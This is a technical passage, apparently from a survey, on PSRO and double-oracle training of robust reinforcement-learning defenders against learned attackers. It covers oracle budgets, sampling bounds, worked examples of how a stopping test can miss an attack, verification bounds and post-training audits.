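A response trained from random weights has to relearn basic skills in every round. For example, a robot would have to learn to walk again before it could learn to withstand a new kind of push. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a parallel version of PSRO to reduce this repeated work. It fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each against the ones below it in a hierarchy. The opponents are slightly out of date, so this version only approximates the original loop. Another approach in the survey, NeuPL, stores the whole population in one network, so that a skill learned for one policy is available to the others.

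Copying the weights of an earlier policy and continuing training is simpler, but the copy inherits the earlier policy's blind spots. If an attacker has never learned to use a certain attack, small adjustments to its weights may not produce it, and the new policy may end up almost identical to the old one. Someone with enough computing power can train several responses in each round, some from copied weights and some from random ones, and keep the one that scores highest against the mixture.

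The optimiser, the software that adjusts the weights, often stores running averages of its past adjustments. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many public PSRO programs carry these averages over from one response to the next, and that clearing them at the start of each round generally improved the results.

With a fixed training budget, training more responses leaves fewer episodes to improve each one. Two million episodes could train 200 responses for 10,000 episodes each, or 8 responses for 250,000 each. Early responses don't need to be very good. According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO still converges in finite games if training has some chance of finding a better response whenever one exists. The final responses matter more, because the measured gap depends on them.

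A budget that grows from round to round fits both facts. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues increased it from 25,000 to 250,000 episodes per round, with at most 20 rounds. They also rated how sensitive the results were to each setting, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (very). The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, scored 4. The length of the exploration phase scored 3, the number of episodes 2 and the batch size 1. Trying several learning rates may therefore be a better use of computing time than lengthening every run.

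### Which mixture to train against

If the best responses are exact, training against the equilibrium of the restricted game leads to an equilibrium of the full game. But the restricted game's equilibrium often gives most policies a probability of zero, so a new policy never trains against them. It therefore never encounters the situations that only those opponents would lead it into, and its behavior there is arbitrary. The other player may be able to exploit this in the next round.

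Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum probability. One of their methods, projected replicator dynamics, repeatedly raises the probability of policies that do better than average:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i \big[ (Ay)_i - x^\top A y \big].$$

The method keeps each policy's probability at or above $\gamma$ divided by the number of policies. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and 20 policies, each policy keeps a probability of at least 2 per cent. Of the values tested, 0.4 worked best for reducing the gap in Leduc poker with the parallel version.

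A minimum probability also means that the new policy responds to a mixture that differs from the equilibrium mixture. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, moving 40 per cent of the probability can change a policy's expected payoff by up to 0.8. The gap should therefore be calculated from responses to the equilibrium mixtures, even if earlier training used a minimum probability.

Later results do not always favour smoothing. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several mixtures in 13-card Goofspiel, where both players bid for prizes simultaneously. It measures population exploitability, the lowest exploitability achievable by mixing the policies found so far, averaged over the two players. The table gives the results after 153.6 million training steps. AlphaRank weights policies by how often they would survive in a simulated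 evolutionary process. The last column shows a variant that also rewards new policies for acting differently from old ones.

| Mixture to train against | Ordinary training | With diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the restricted game | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| AlphaRank | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.230 | 0.149 |

Projected replicator dynamics did worst, with almost twice the population exploitability of the equilibrium mixture. The best choice seems to depend on the game, so it is worth testing more than one on a smaller version of the problem.

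### Rewarding policies for being different

A diversity reward changes the training objective from the payoff alone to

$$\text{payoff against the mixture} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{difference from the existing policies},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The survey distinguishes two ways to measure the difference. Behavioural diversity compares the actions the policies take or the situations they reach. Response diversity compares their payoffs against the opponents found so far.

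Neither guarantees a useful policy. A robot that waves an arm while it walks behaves differently from one that doesn't, but the same pushes may knock it over. A policy with unusual payoffs may lose in a new way. The survey cites Yao and colleagues, who observed that widening the range of payoffs in the table doesn't necessarily bring a population closer to equilibrium. They proposed enlarging the set of strategies that mixtures of the population can reproduce, and proved that a larger set means lower population exploitability.

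In Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel results, the reward clearly helped with two of the four mixtures by the end of training. For the other two, the difference was within the variation between runs. One eighth of the way through training, all four populations were more exploitable with the reward than without it. The reward also makes the new policy a less exact best response. If the difference measure runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the policy with the highest total may earn up to 0.1 less than the true best response. Leaving the reward out is therefore safer when training the responses that determine the gap.

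### How many episodes the payoff table needs

Each payoff in the table is an average over simulated episodes, so it contains random error. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error without any assumption about how the payoffs vary, except that they lie in a known range. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the average of $n$ independent episodes, then

$$\Pr\big( |\hat{A}_{ij} - A_{ij}| \ge \eta \big) \;\le\; 2 \exp\!\Big( -\frac{n \eta^2}{2} \Big).$$

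Suppose each player has 20 policies, so the table has 400 cells, and every cell should be within 0.05 of its true value with 95 per cent confidence overall. The probability that at least one cell is wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate cells. It is therefore enough that $400 \times 2\exp(-n\eta^2/2) \le 0.05$, which gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\eta^2} \ln\!\Big( \frac{2 \times 400}{0.05} \Big) \;=\; 800 \times \ln 16{,}000 \;\approx\; 7{,}700 .$$

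The whole table needs about 3.1 million episodes. For 95 per cent confidence in a single cell, about 2,950 episodes would be enough, and 95 per cent confidence in all 400 cells at once takes only 2.6 times as many per cell. Halving the error to 0.025 increases the total more, because it takes four times as many episodes, or 12.4 million.

Errors of at most $\eta$ in every cell change the gap of a pair of mixtures in the restricted game by at most $2\eta$, according to the bound from the work on CAP-DO. An exact equilibrium of the estimated table therefore has a gap of at most 0.1 in the true restricted game.

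Fewer episodes may be enough if payoffs vary little from one episode to the next. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the normal approximation gives about 240 episodes per cell for the same error and confidence. In a symmetric game, more than half the cells don't need estimating, because each payoff above the diagonal is the negative of one below it, and the diagonal is zero. A 20-by-20 table then has 190 cells to estimate.

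Estimating the full-game gap does not require such a precise table. Once the mixtures and the two new responses are fixed, the gap depends on only two payoffs, that of the defender's response against the attacker's mixture and that of the defender's mixture against the attacker's response. By the same inequality, about 3,500 new episodes for each are enough to estimate both within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. An inaccurate table may lead to a poor choice of mixture, but new episodes still measure that mixture's payoff without bias. Reusing the episodes that determined the mixture would make it look better than it is, because the linear program gives more weight to policies that scored well by luck.

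### Sharing training data between the players

Standard PSRO runs separate training episodes for each player. In joint experience best response, Bighashdel and colleagues let both players follow their current mixtures and train both responses on the same recorded episodes. This halves the number of training episodes in a two-player game, for example from two million to one million over 100 rounds with 10,000 episodes per response.

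The drawback is that the recordings contain only situations that the current mixtures reach. A best response may depend on an action that neither mixture ever takes, and the data don't include what would follow that action. The method worked well in Kuhn poker, where the recordings covered every situation. In the larger Leduc poker, its gap stopped shrinking while standard PSRO's gap continued to shrink.

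The most successful remedy was to record play in which each player, with probability $\delta$ at each step, follows the response it is currently training and otherwise follows its mixture. With $\delta = 0.5$, this came close to the result of standard PSRO in Leduc poker while using half as many training episodes. Training separate responses in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million episodes.

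Bighashdel and colleagues prove that if each response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best against these altered opponents, the final mixtures form an equilibrium to within $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At $\delta = 0.5$ the second term equals $R$, so the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also applies the chance $\delta$ of following the other policy only once per episode, although it arises at each step. With $\delta = 0.1$ and ten steps, a player follows the other policy at least once in 65 per cent of episodes. The evidence for this method is therefore experimental.

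The reported savings cover only training. If each cell of the payoff table took 1,000 simulated games, a table with 100 policies per player would add 10 million games, and the savings would reduce the total only from 12 million to 11 million.

### Doing without the full payoff table

Liu and colleagues examine how many games are needed to fill in the payoff table. When each of $N$ players gains an $M$-th policy, the table gains $M^N - (M-1)^N$ cells. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per cell, filling the new cells takes about 3.4 million games, while they estimate that training a response takes around 10,000. With two players, there are only 19 new cells, which take 19,000 games, so the problem is much less severe with one attacker and one defender.

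Simulation-free PSRO uses the results of training episodes instead of running separate simulations. It also limits each player to a fixed number of policies, because a larger population leaves fewer training episodes for each opponent. A limit of 30 worked well in the games tested. Once a player reaches the limit, each new policy replaces an old one.

Removing the policy with the lowest average payoff could be a mistake, since it may be the only one that beats a strong opponent. Liu and colleagues find an equilibrium of the rough payoff table, put the policies it uses in a group, and repeat with the remaining policies until every policy belongs to a group. They then remove the policy with the smallest probability in the last group. In Leduc poker, removing policies at random gave clearly worse results, as did setting no limit on the number of policies.

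Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. The new method also reached lower exploitability in the two-player games.

But the table is unreliable, because much of the data comes from early in training, when the new policy was weaker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to choose the final mixture. The proof that the double oracle algorithm stops also requires the restricted game to keep growing, so it no longer applies when policies are deleted. If the program deletes an old attack, the defender may become vulnerable to it again. It would be safer to store deleted attackers and test the final defender mixture against all of them.

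### Choosing among several candidate responses

Zhang and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a response may beat the current mixture without making the population much better. They prove that for any rule that chooses the training mixture from the payoff table alone, and for any starting policy, there is a game in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first, even with exact responses. The bigger-number game, where each response is just one higher than the last, shows how this can happen. In some of these games, a different rule would reach an equilibrium with $S$ policies after at most $S + 2$ additions, but it would need payoffs for policies that the loop has not found yet.

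Their algorithm, Global PSRO, approximates such a rule by trying several additions before choosing one. It trains responses to the equilibrium mixture and to a number of random mixtures, using a single network that receives the mixture as an extra input. For each candidate response, it then estimates how low population exploitability would be if that candidate joined the population. It does so by adjusting a mixture over the enlarged population while training an opponent against that mixture, much as anytime PSRO does. Finally, it adds the best candidate and the opponent trained against the enlarged population.

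In 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO reached a population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with equilibrium mixtures and the same number of training steps. The best competing method, a version of NeuPL, reached 0.132. Global PSRO and NeuPL both share one network between policies, so sharing does not explain the whole improvement. When Zhang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random, the results were much worse, which suggests that the selection step accounts for most of the improvement.

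Ordinary PSRO slightly outperformed Global PSRO in Kuhn poker, and one version of NeuPL was ahead of it in Goofspiel after the first eighth of the training. The Goofspiel figures are estimates based on trained opponents, because exact best responses required too much computation. If these opponents missed some weaknesses, the true exploitability is higher. Low population exploitability also means only that a good mixture of the policies exists, and the defender still has to find it.

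### Responses written as computer code

A policy can also be a program instead of a neural network. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each response as code. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the main opponents or a description of how they play. People can read the resulting programs, which helps them find out why an attack works.

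Hennes and colleagues tried three ways of producing a response. The simplest was to use the first program the model wrote. In the second, the model rewrote a losing program up to ten times, using that program's score against the mixture. The most elaborate, AlphaEvolve, kept many programs and had the model produce variations of the better ones.

After 20 rounds, they tested the results in matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs. Some of these always play the same move, while others try to predict the opponent's next move.

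| Method | Average result per match | Loss to the most damaging opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Rewriting, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| First program, with opponents described in words | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| PSRO with an LSTM network | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The comparison with PSRO is less impressive than it looks. Choosing each move at random has an expected result of 0 against every opponent, so a policy that loses 109 points on average has not learned to play well. Random play is also more robust than all three code-writing methods, because its expected loss is 0 even against the most damaging opponent. The programs' advantage over random play is that they exploit weak opponents.

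The rewriting method also doesn't reliably produce a best response, because it stops as soon as a program no longer loses to the mixture. In a symmetric game like this one, every policy in the equilibrium mixture breaks even against it, so a copy of one of these policies would pass even if a much better response existed.

### Signs of a poorly trained oracle

Comparing a new defender policy's payoff against the attacker's mixture with $w$, the value of the restricted game, catches many training failures with little computation. The best policies already in the defender's population earn $w$ against that mixture, so a new policy that earns less is not a best response. If $w$ is 0.30 and the new policy earns 0.22, it falls short of the best response by at least 0.08, apart from sampling error. A policy that earns more than $w$ is an improvement but may still not be a best response.

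The reward curve rises and then levels off whether training finds the best response or stops at a local optimum. Repeating the run with different random starting weights can reveal the difference. If three runs level off at 0.35, 0.36 and 0.61, the first two fell short of the best response. If all three level off at 0.35, they may have found the best response or may all have stopped at the same local optimum. Bighashdel and colleagues trained three networks with different starting weights when they estimated the gap in their simulated movement games. They doubled the usual number of episodes to 100,000 and used the best of the three networks.

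With too little exploration, a policy settles on a few actions before it has tried the alternatives. Logging the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over actions, helps detect this. With four actions, entropy is about 1.39 when all are equally likely and 0 when the policy always picks the same one. If entropy drops close to 0 while the reward is still low, the policy has probably stopped exploring too soon. Counting how often the policy tried each action in each kind of situation can show what it has yet to explore. Lanctot and colleagues began each run with random actions and shifted gradually to the learned policy over as many as 250,000 steps.

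Forgetting is easy to miss in the average reward. Suppose these are a defender's payoffs against three attackers during one training run:

| Attacker | Share of the mixture | Payoff halfway | Payoff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 70% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 25% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| a3 | 5% | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The policy has lost its ability to handle a3, but the run appears to be going well because the average rises from 0.245 to 0.385. If the policy had kept that ability while improving against a1, the average would be 0.455. The policy trains less against rarer opponents. In 10,000 episodes, an opponent with 2 per cent of the mixture appears only about 200 times. Logging the payoff against each opponent separately shows when the policy gets worse against one of them, and saving the policy at regular intervals makes it possible to go back to an earlier version. A loss to an opponent with zero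 probability is different, because the response was never trained to beat that opponent.

Near-duplicate policies appear in the payoff table as two nearly identical rows or columns. If each cell may be off by 0.05, differences of up to 0.1 could be noise. Two policies can have similar payoffs against the current opponents and still act differently, so it helps to compare their actions in the same situations. Duplicates do little harm in an equilibrium mixture, but they distort a mixture with equal probabilities, where five copies of one attack together get five times the probability of a single copy.

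If a new policy duplicates an old one, the loop may have reached an equilibrium, or the search may have failed. Retraining from random weights, with more exploration and a larger training budget, can help distinguish the two.

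## Why the stopping test can pass on an exploitable policy

PSRO can stop with a measured gap of zero while the defender's mixture is still highly exploitable, because the measured gap is zero whether the players are at equilibrium or the search has failed to find a better response. Three separate errors determine how far the measured gap is from the true one.

### The error budget

Let $x$ and $y$ be the current mixtures. The exact best responses would earn the defender $u$ against $y$ and hold $x$ down to $\ell$. The trained responses achieve $u'$ and $\ell'$ instead. A trained response cannot beat the best one, so $u' \le u$ and $\ell' \ge \ell$. The program doesn't know $u'$ and $\ell'$ exactly either, and estimates them from simulated episodes as $\hat u$ and $\hat \ell$. Adding and subtracting these numbers gives

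$$
u - \ell \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat u - \hat \ell)}_{\text{measured gap}} + \underbrace{(u - u')}_{\text{defender's shortfall}} + \underbrace{(\ell' - \ell)}_{\text{attacker's shortfall}} + \underbrace{(u' - \hat u) + (\hat \ell - \ell')}_{\text{sampling error}} .
$$

Running more evaluation episodes shrinks the sampling error, which can have either sign, but not the shortfalls, which are never negative, because the episodes measure only the trained response and not the best one. Suppose the estimates are 0.31 and 0.29, each accurate to within 0.05, and the attacker's training missed an attack that would lower the defender's payoff by a further 0.6. The measured gap is 0.02, but the true gap is at least 0.52.

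The measured gap can be negative, although the true gap cannot. A measured gap of −0.3 therefore means that, apart from sampling error, the two responses together fall short of the best possible responses by at least 0.3. Liang and colleagues' outline of PSRO stops as soon as the measured gap is zero or less, so it would accept such a run as finished. A negative gap is instead a reason to return to training.

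### How GRAD's convergence proof uses the budget

GRAD, short for "game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense", is the version of PSRO that Liang and colleagues built to protect simulated robots from disturbed observations and actions. They prove that it converges to an approximate equilibrium if episodes have limited length and the policy has a fixed number of discrete actions.

The proof assumes that each trained response is within $\epsilon/4$ of optimal. If the loop stops when the measured gap is below $\epsilon/2$, the error budget gives

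$$
u - \ell \;<\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{4} + \frac{\epsilon}{4} \;=\; \epsilon ,
$$

so neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. To guarantee a true gap below 0.2, for example, both responses must be within 0.05 of optimal and the measured gap must be below 0.1. The proof leaves out sampling error. If each of the two estimated payoffs may be off by $\eta$, the limit rises to $\epsilon + 2\eta$.

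The loop always stops in a finite game. While the measured gap is $\epsilon/2$ or more, at least one response improves on the restricted game's value $w$ by $\epsilon/4$ or more. No policy already in the population does that, so the response must be new, and there are only finitely many policies to add. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the responses, so the loop stops even with a bad oracle, but then there is no reason to trust the result.

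Nothing in training verifies that the responses are within $\epsilon/4$ of optimal. Checking this would require the payoff of the best response, which is what the oracle was supposed to find. Further search may find a better response, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the current response is good enough. Suppose each training run has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the best attack. The probability that ten runs all miss it is about 35 per cent, and getting this below 5 per cent takes 29 runs. In practice nobody knows the chance per run, and it is zero if the attacker's network cannot represent the attack.

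Other convergence results for PSRO and related algorithms have the same limitation. Bighashdel and colleagues assume nearly optimal responses in their theorem on shared training data, an assumption they say "abstracts away the mechanism used to obtain the best response". Wang and colleagues prove their theorems on virtual double oracle for exact payoffs and study learned responses only in experiments. Dinh and colleagues list the total running time of PSRO as unknown because its responses are approximate.

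### An attacker oracle that misses one attack

The game with four policies on each side shows how the test fails. These are the defender's payoffs again:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| d2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| d3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d4 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Suppose the defender's oracle is exact, but the attacker's oracle never finds a3 and returns the best of the other three attacks. As before, the loop starts with d1 and a1, and the oracles return d2 and a2. The solution of the second restricted game is d2 against a2.

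In the second round, the defender's oracle returns d3, which earns 1 against a2. The best attack on d2 is a3, which would give the defender −1. The attacker's faulty oracle instead returns a2, which gives the defender 0 and is already in the population.

The third restricted game has the policies d1, d2 and d3 and the attacks a1 and a2. Policy d2 does better than d1 against both attacks, so d1 gets no weight. If the defender plays d2 with probability $q$ and d3 with probability $r$, its payoffs are $q - 2r$ against a1 and $r$ against a2. These are equal when $q = 3/4$ and $r = 1/4$, which gives the mixture (0, 3/4, 1/4, 0) and a value of 1/4. The attacker plays a1 with probability 1/4 and a2 with probability 3/4. No defender policy earns more than 1/4 against this mixture, and none of a1, a2 and a4 reduces the defender's payoff below 1/4, so the measured gap is 0 and the loop stops.

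But a3 holds the defender to

$$
\tfrac{3}{4} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 \;=\; -\tfrac{3}{4} ,
$$

so the true gap is $1/4 - (-3/4) = 1$. The attacker's shortfall accounts for all of it.

| Round | Defender's mixture | Reported worst case | True worst case | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | d2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | 1 |

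In the faulty run, the measured gap falls steadily from 2 to 1 to 0. With exact oracles, it stayed at 2 for two rounds before falling to 0, so the faulty run appears to converge better than the correct one. The reported value of 1/4 is also too high, since the most the defender can guarantee is 0, the value of the full game.

The defender's population has included d1, which earns 2 against a3, from the start, but the linear program does not use it because a3 is not in the table. If someone found a3 by other means and added it, the next solution would be the true equilibrium mixture (1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0), without any further training.

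### The proof's other assumptions

GRAD's proof also requires the number of policies to be finite. Liang and colleagues derive this from the limited episode length and the discrete actions, but the number of possible observations must be finite too. For example, a robot that chooses between two actions based on its knee angle could switch at any angle, so there are infinitely many possible policies.

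A computer can store only finitely many networks, but there are too many for this to put a useful limit on the number of rounds. GRAD's networks have an LSTM layer with 64 units and 64 inputs, which takes about 33,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, the number of possible settings for this layer alone has about 318,000 digits.

The proof counts only deterministic policies, whereas PPO trains policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. This mismatch is easy to fix in principle, because at least one best response to a fixed mixture is always deterministic. The user can make the trained policy always take its most likely action, but this changes the policy, so the payoffs in the table must come from the deterministic version.

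The assumption of discrete actions fails in GRAD's experiments because the simulated robots have continuous actions. The proposition therefore doesn't cover the runs in which GRAD outperformed earlier defences. Rounding the actions to a grid would restore the assumption, but a robot with ten motors and five settings for each would have almost ten million actions to choose from at every step.

A limited episode length is easier to accept, because simulators usually end an episode after a fixed number of steps. The cut-off matters little if rewards $t$ steps ahead are discounted by a factor of $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the discounted rewards after the cut-off add up to less than half a per cent of the largest single-step reward. But a deployed system may run for much longer than a training episode, and the game then leaves out attacks that take longer than an episode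 to do their damage.

The proof also requires every unfinished round to add a new policy. In a finite game, a program can check whether a response is already on its list. Two training runs almost never end with identical weights, so a check for identical networks would treat every response as new, and the loop would never stop. Testing the gap avoids this because a response that truly improves on $w$ by $\epsilon/4$ cannot be a copy of an old one. Adam and colleagues chose the gap as the stopping test for continuous games partly because it is more general than waiting for repeated strategies. With estimated payoffs, though, a copy can look like an improvement by chance, so the threshold must be larger than the sampling error.

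Most of these failures can be fixed. The theorem of Adam and colleagues allows infinitely many policies and continuous actions. It would apply to networks with bounded weights if small changes in the weights caused only small changes in the payoff. But it still requires each response to be optimal over the whole strategy set, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

### Convergence relative to what training can find

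Without that guarantee, the loop can converge only relative to the policies that training can produce. *GANGs* (2017) defines this kind of equilibrium for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitation data and another tries to tell it from real data. A player's resource-bounded best response is a best strategy among those it can compute as a best response with its limited resources. In a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by switching to its resource-bounded best response. A later version of the work, *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), justifies settling for this equilibrium on the grounds that computing even a nearly optimal response is generally intractable in these games.

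In the four-by-four example, the attacker's set contains a1, a2 and a4, and the final mixtures are an exact equilibrium relative to that set. Liang and colleagues similarly consider GRAD's finished agent "robust to the attacks learned by the adversary".

The network's design limits the set of attacks, since a network without memory cannot represent an attack that depends on what the defender did ten steps ago. The optimiser limits it further, because it may never find the weights for a good attack even if they exist. The set also depends on the training budget and the starting weights, so a mixture may be an equilibrium for attackers trained for ten million steps but exploitable by attackers trained for a hundred million. A real attacker may use a different network, a different training method or no training at all.

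When more computation always helps, a best response may not exist. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) gives the example of a player who must find a secret from an encoded version of it. If no fast algorithm can decode it, the player can always do a little better by making more guesses. If the secret is one of $2^{64}$ possible keys, a million extra guesses raise the chance of success by only about 1 in 18 trillion. Ignoring such negligible gains restores an equilibrium in some of these games. A longer search for attacks on a trained policy can gain much more. For example, newly trained attackers have beaten Go programs that were stronger than any human player.

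### Why the attacker's oracle matters more to the defender

The true worst case of the defender's mixture is $\ell$, but the loop reports $\ell'$, which is too high by exactly the attacker's shortfall. If the attacker's oracle is exact, the reported worst case is correct, apart from sampling error, however badly the defender's policies perform.

Suppose in the same four-by-four game the attacker's oracle is exact but the defender's oracle never finds d3. In the second round, the attacker's oracle returns a3 in response to d2, while the defender's oracle returns d2 again. The third restricted game has the policies d1 and d2 and the attacks a1, a2 and a3. The defender plays d1 with probability 1/4 and d2 with probability 3/4, and the attacker plays a2 with probability 3/4 and a3 with probability 1/4. The value is −1/4, and neither oracle finds an improvement, so the loop stops. Against the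 attacker's mixture, d3 would have had a payoff of 3/4.

| | Attacker's oracle misses a3 | Defender's oracle misses d3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's final mixture | 0, 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4, 0, 0 |
| Measured gap | 0 | 0 |
| True gap | 1 | 1 |
| Reported worst case | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| True worst case | −3/4 | −1/4 |

The measured gap and the true gap are the same in both runs. With the weak defender oracle, the defender does 1/4 worse than with the best mixture but its guarantee is correct, while with the weak attacker oracle its guarantee is wrong by 1. When computing time is limited, spending more of it on the final attacker than on the final defender response therefore makes sense.

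Some games allow an exact attacker oracle alongside a learned defender oracle. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) studies a team of defenders that all follow one fixed rule, such as moving towards the nearest attacker. The defence can influence them only by hiding parts of the map from each defender before the game. With two defenders on a map of 200 locations, there may be up to $2^{400}$ ways to do this, so a network trained with PPO chooses what to hide. The attackers have three rules to choose from, and the program finds the best one by comparing each rule's average result in simulation.

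Frost and colleagues point out that they have no bound on the error of the learned oracle, and they call the result an "empirical equilibrium". Averaged over ten random starting positions for each setting, the number of flags captured fell from 0.80 to 0.50 in one setting, from 1.30 to 0.60 in another and from 1.40 to 0.65 on the largest map. In some of the cases without improvement, they could not tell whether there was no better way of hiding the map or the oracle had failed to find it. Where captures fell to zero, the oracle could not have missed a better defence, because no defence can do better than that. A defender that reaches a known limit on the payoff therefore doesn't need an exact oracle to show that it has no better response.

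The attacker's oracle is exact here only because the threat model contains just three attacking rules.

### Checking learned proposals by exact search

A method can rely heavily on training without weakening its guarantee if an exact search makes the final check. CAP-DO (Wang and colleagues, July 2026) uses a trained model to propose the starting policies, but its certificate comes from a search through every choice that either player has in the full game.

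In the largest test, with 9,880 choices per player, the program calculates the expected payoff of every choice against the opponent's current mixture. For a mixture of 50 policies, this requires 494,000 payoffs, compared with almost 98 million in the full matrix. If the program runs out of rounds before the gap is small enough, it marks the result as uncertified or hands the game to another solver. With up to ten rounds of additions, the program certified the results of all 150 test runs, after an average of 4.4 best-response searches.

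Wang and colleagues also tested skipping the search, in a smaller version with 16 sites. They solved the restricted game that the model proposed and used the solution unchecked. With the simpler of two models, this solution was sometimes poor, and the 95th percentile of the true gap was 0.53 on a normalised payoff scale. The 95th percentile was only 0.04 when the exact algorithm continued from the same kind of proposal.

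Finding an exact best response by listing every strategy becomes impossible as the number of choices grows. A player who picks 10 of 100 sites has about 17 trillion choices. An attacker who selects one of three perturbations at each of 100 steps has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ sequences, even if the attacker never reacts to the defender. Some problems have a structure that makes listing unnecessary. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the robot's best path without comparing all paths, and Adam and colleagues found exact best responses in their Colonel Blotto games with mixed-integer programming, which can rule out large groups of strategies at once. These methods also need an explicit formula for the payoff, which a simulator doesn't provide.

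### Bounding every perturbation at once

Another way to get a valid guarantee is to calculate a payoff that no attack can push the defender below, without finding the worst attack. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) do this for policies that control simple machines in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Finding the exact set of outputs that a network can produce from a set of inputs is NP-hard for common networks, so in general no fast method is known. They instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one.

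They describe the sets as zonotopes, which have a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ of directions:

$$
\{\, c + G\beta \;:\; \text{every entry of } \beta \text{ lies between } -1 \text{ and } 1 \,\} .
$$

The initial set contains every observation within $\epsilon$ of the true one. A linear layer $Ah + b$ maps the set exactly, turning the centre into $Ac + b$ and the directions into $AG$. The other layers apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and this requires an approximation. If an input $h$ lies between −1 and 1, the output of ReLU lies between $h/2$ and $h/2 + 1/2$. A zonotope can represent this band exactly, but the band allows outputs from −1/2 to 1, whereas the true outputs run from 0 to 1. Each such step may make the set too large, but it never leaves out a possible output.

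The final set contains every action the policy might take under any allowed perturbation. These actions lead to a set of possible next states, and the calculation follows such sets to the end of the episode. In the tasks that Wendl and colleagues verify, the reward at each step is minus the weighted distance to a target. Adding up the worst reward in each set gives a number $L$. Every real attack keeps the system inside the sets, so

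$$
L \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \ell' .
$$

A trained attack gives an upper bound on the true worst case, and the set calculation gives a lower bound. If $L$ and $\ell'$ are close, the worst case is known almost exactly. If they are far apart, either the sets are too large or the attacker missed a stronger attack.

An ordinary policy's output sets often grow too large to be useful. Wendl and colleagues therefore penalize large output sets during training, which teaches the network to respond similarly to all perturbed versions of an observation. They could verify the resulting policies for perturbations up to nine times as large as with standard training. On a navigation task, verification took 2 seconds instead of 423.

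Policies trained against specific attacks held up well under those attacks, but their verified bounds were no better than those of standard training. This fits the concern about weak attacker oracles. However, a low bound doesn't prove that a damaging attack exists, since the sets used to compute it may be too large.

In a double oracle loop, such bounds also miss the benefit of mixing policies if they are computed separately for each policy. If $L_i$ is the bound for defender policy $i$, a mixture $x$ guarantees at least $\sum_i x_i L_i$, which never exceeds the largest $L_i$. In the game with two detectors, each detector has a worst case of 0, so this method would certify 0 for the fair coin instead of 1/2. To certify the benefit of mixing, the calculation would have to apply the same attack to all the policies at once.

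The method also requires a known model of the system and a known limit on the perturbations, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the real system differs from the model. Wendl and colleagues tested it on four small control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Some of their policies became more cautious, and one simulated quadrotor took longer to reach its goal. Wendl and colleagues report that a provable lower bound isn't currently achievable for the more complex simulated robots that Liang and colleagues used. On one of these, a hopping robot, they could test their policies only with random noise and a known attack method, which give an upper bound on worst-case performance but no lower bound.

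## Attacking the finished policy with newly trained opponents

When nobody can prove a bound on the defender's worst case, the remaining check is to attack the finished mixture and measure how far its payoff falls. The attackers from the loop are no use for this because the defender has already trained against them. Auditors instead freeze the defender, train new attackers against it, and record how low each one pushes the payoff and how much computing it needed.

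Suppose the best new attacker holds the mixture $x$ to an average payoff of $\tilde\ell$. The true worst case is at most $\tilde\ell$, since a better attacker may exist, so

$$e(x) \;\ge\; v - \tilde\ell .$$

An audit therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and calculating that bound requires knowing the game value $v$. In Go, if the players take each colour equally often, the value is a win rate of 1/2. An attacker that wins 81 per cent of its games therefore shows that exploitability is at least 0.31. An attacker that wins 42 per cent doesn't establish any exploitability, because a copy of the defender would win 50 per cent. If the value is unknown, the audit can still refute the loop's reported worst case by finding an attacker that does more damage.

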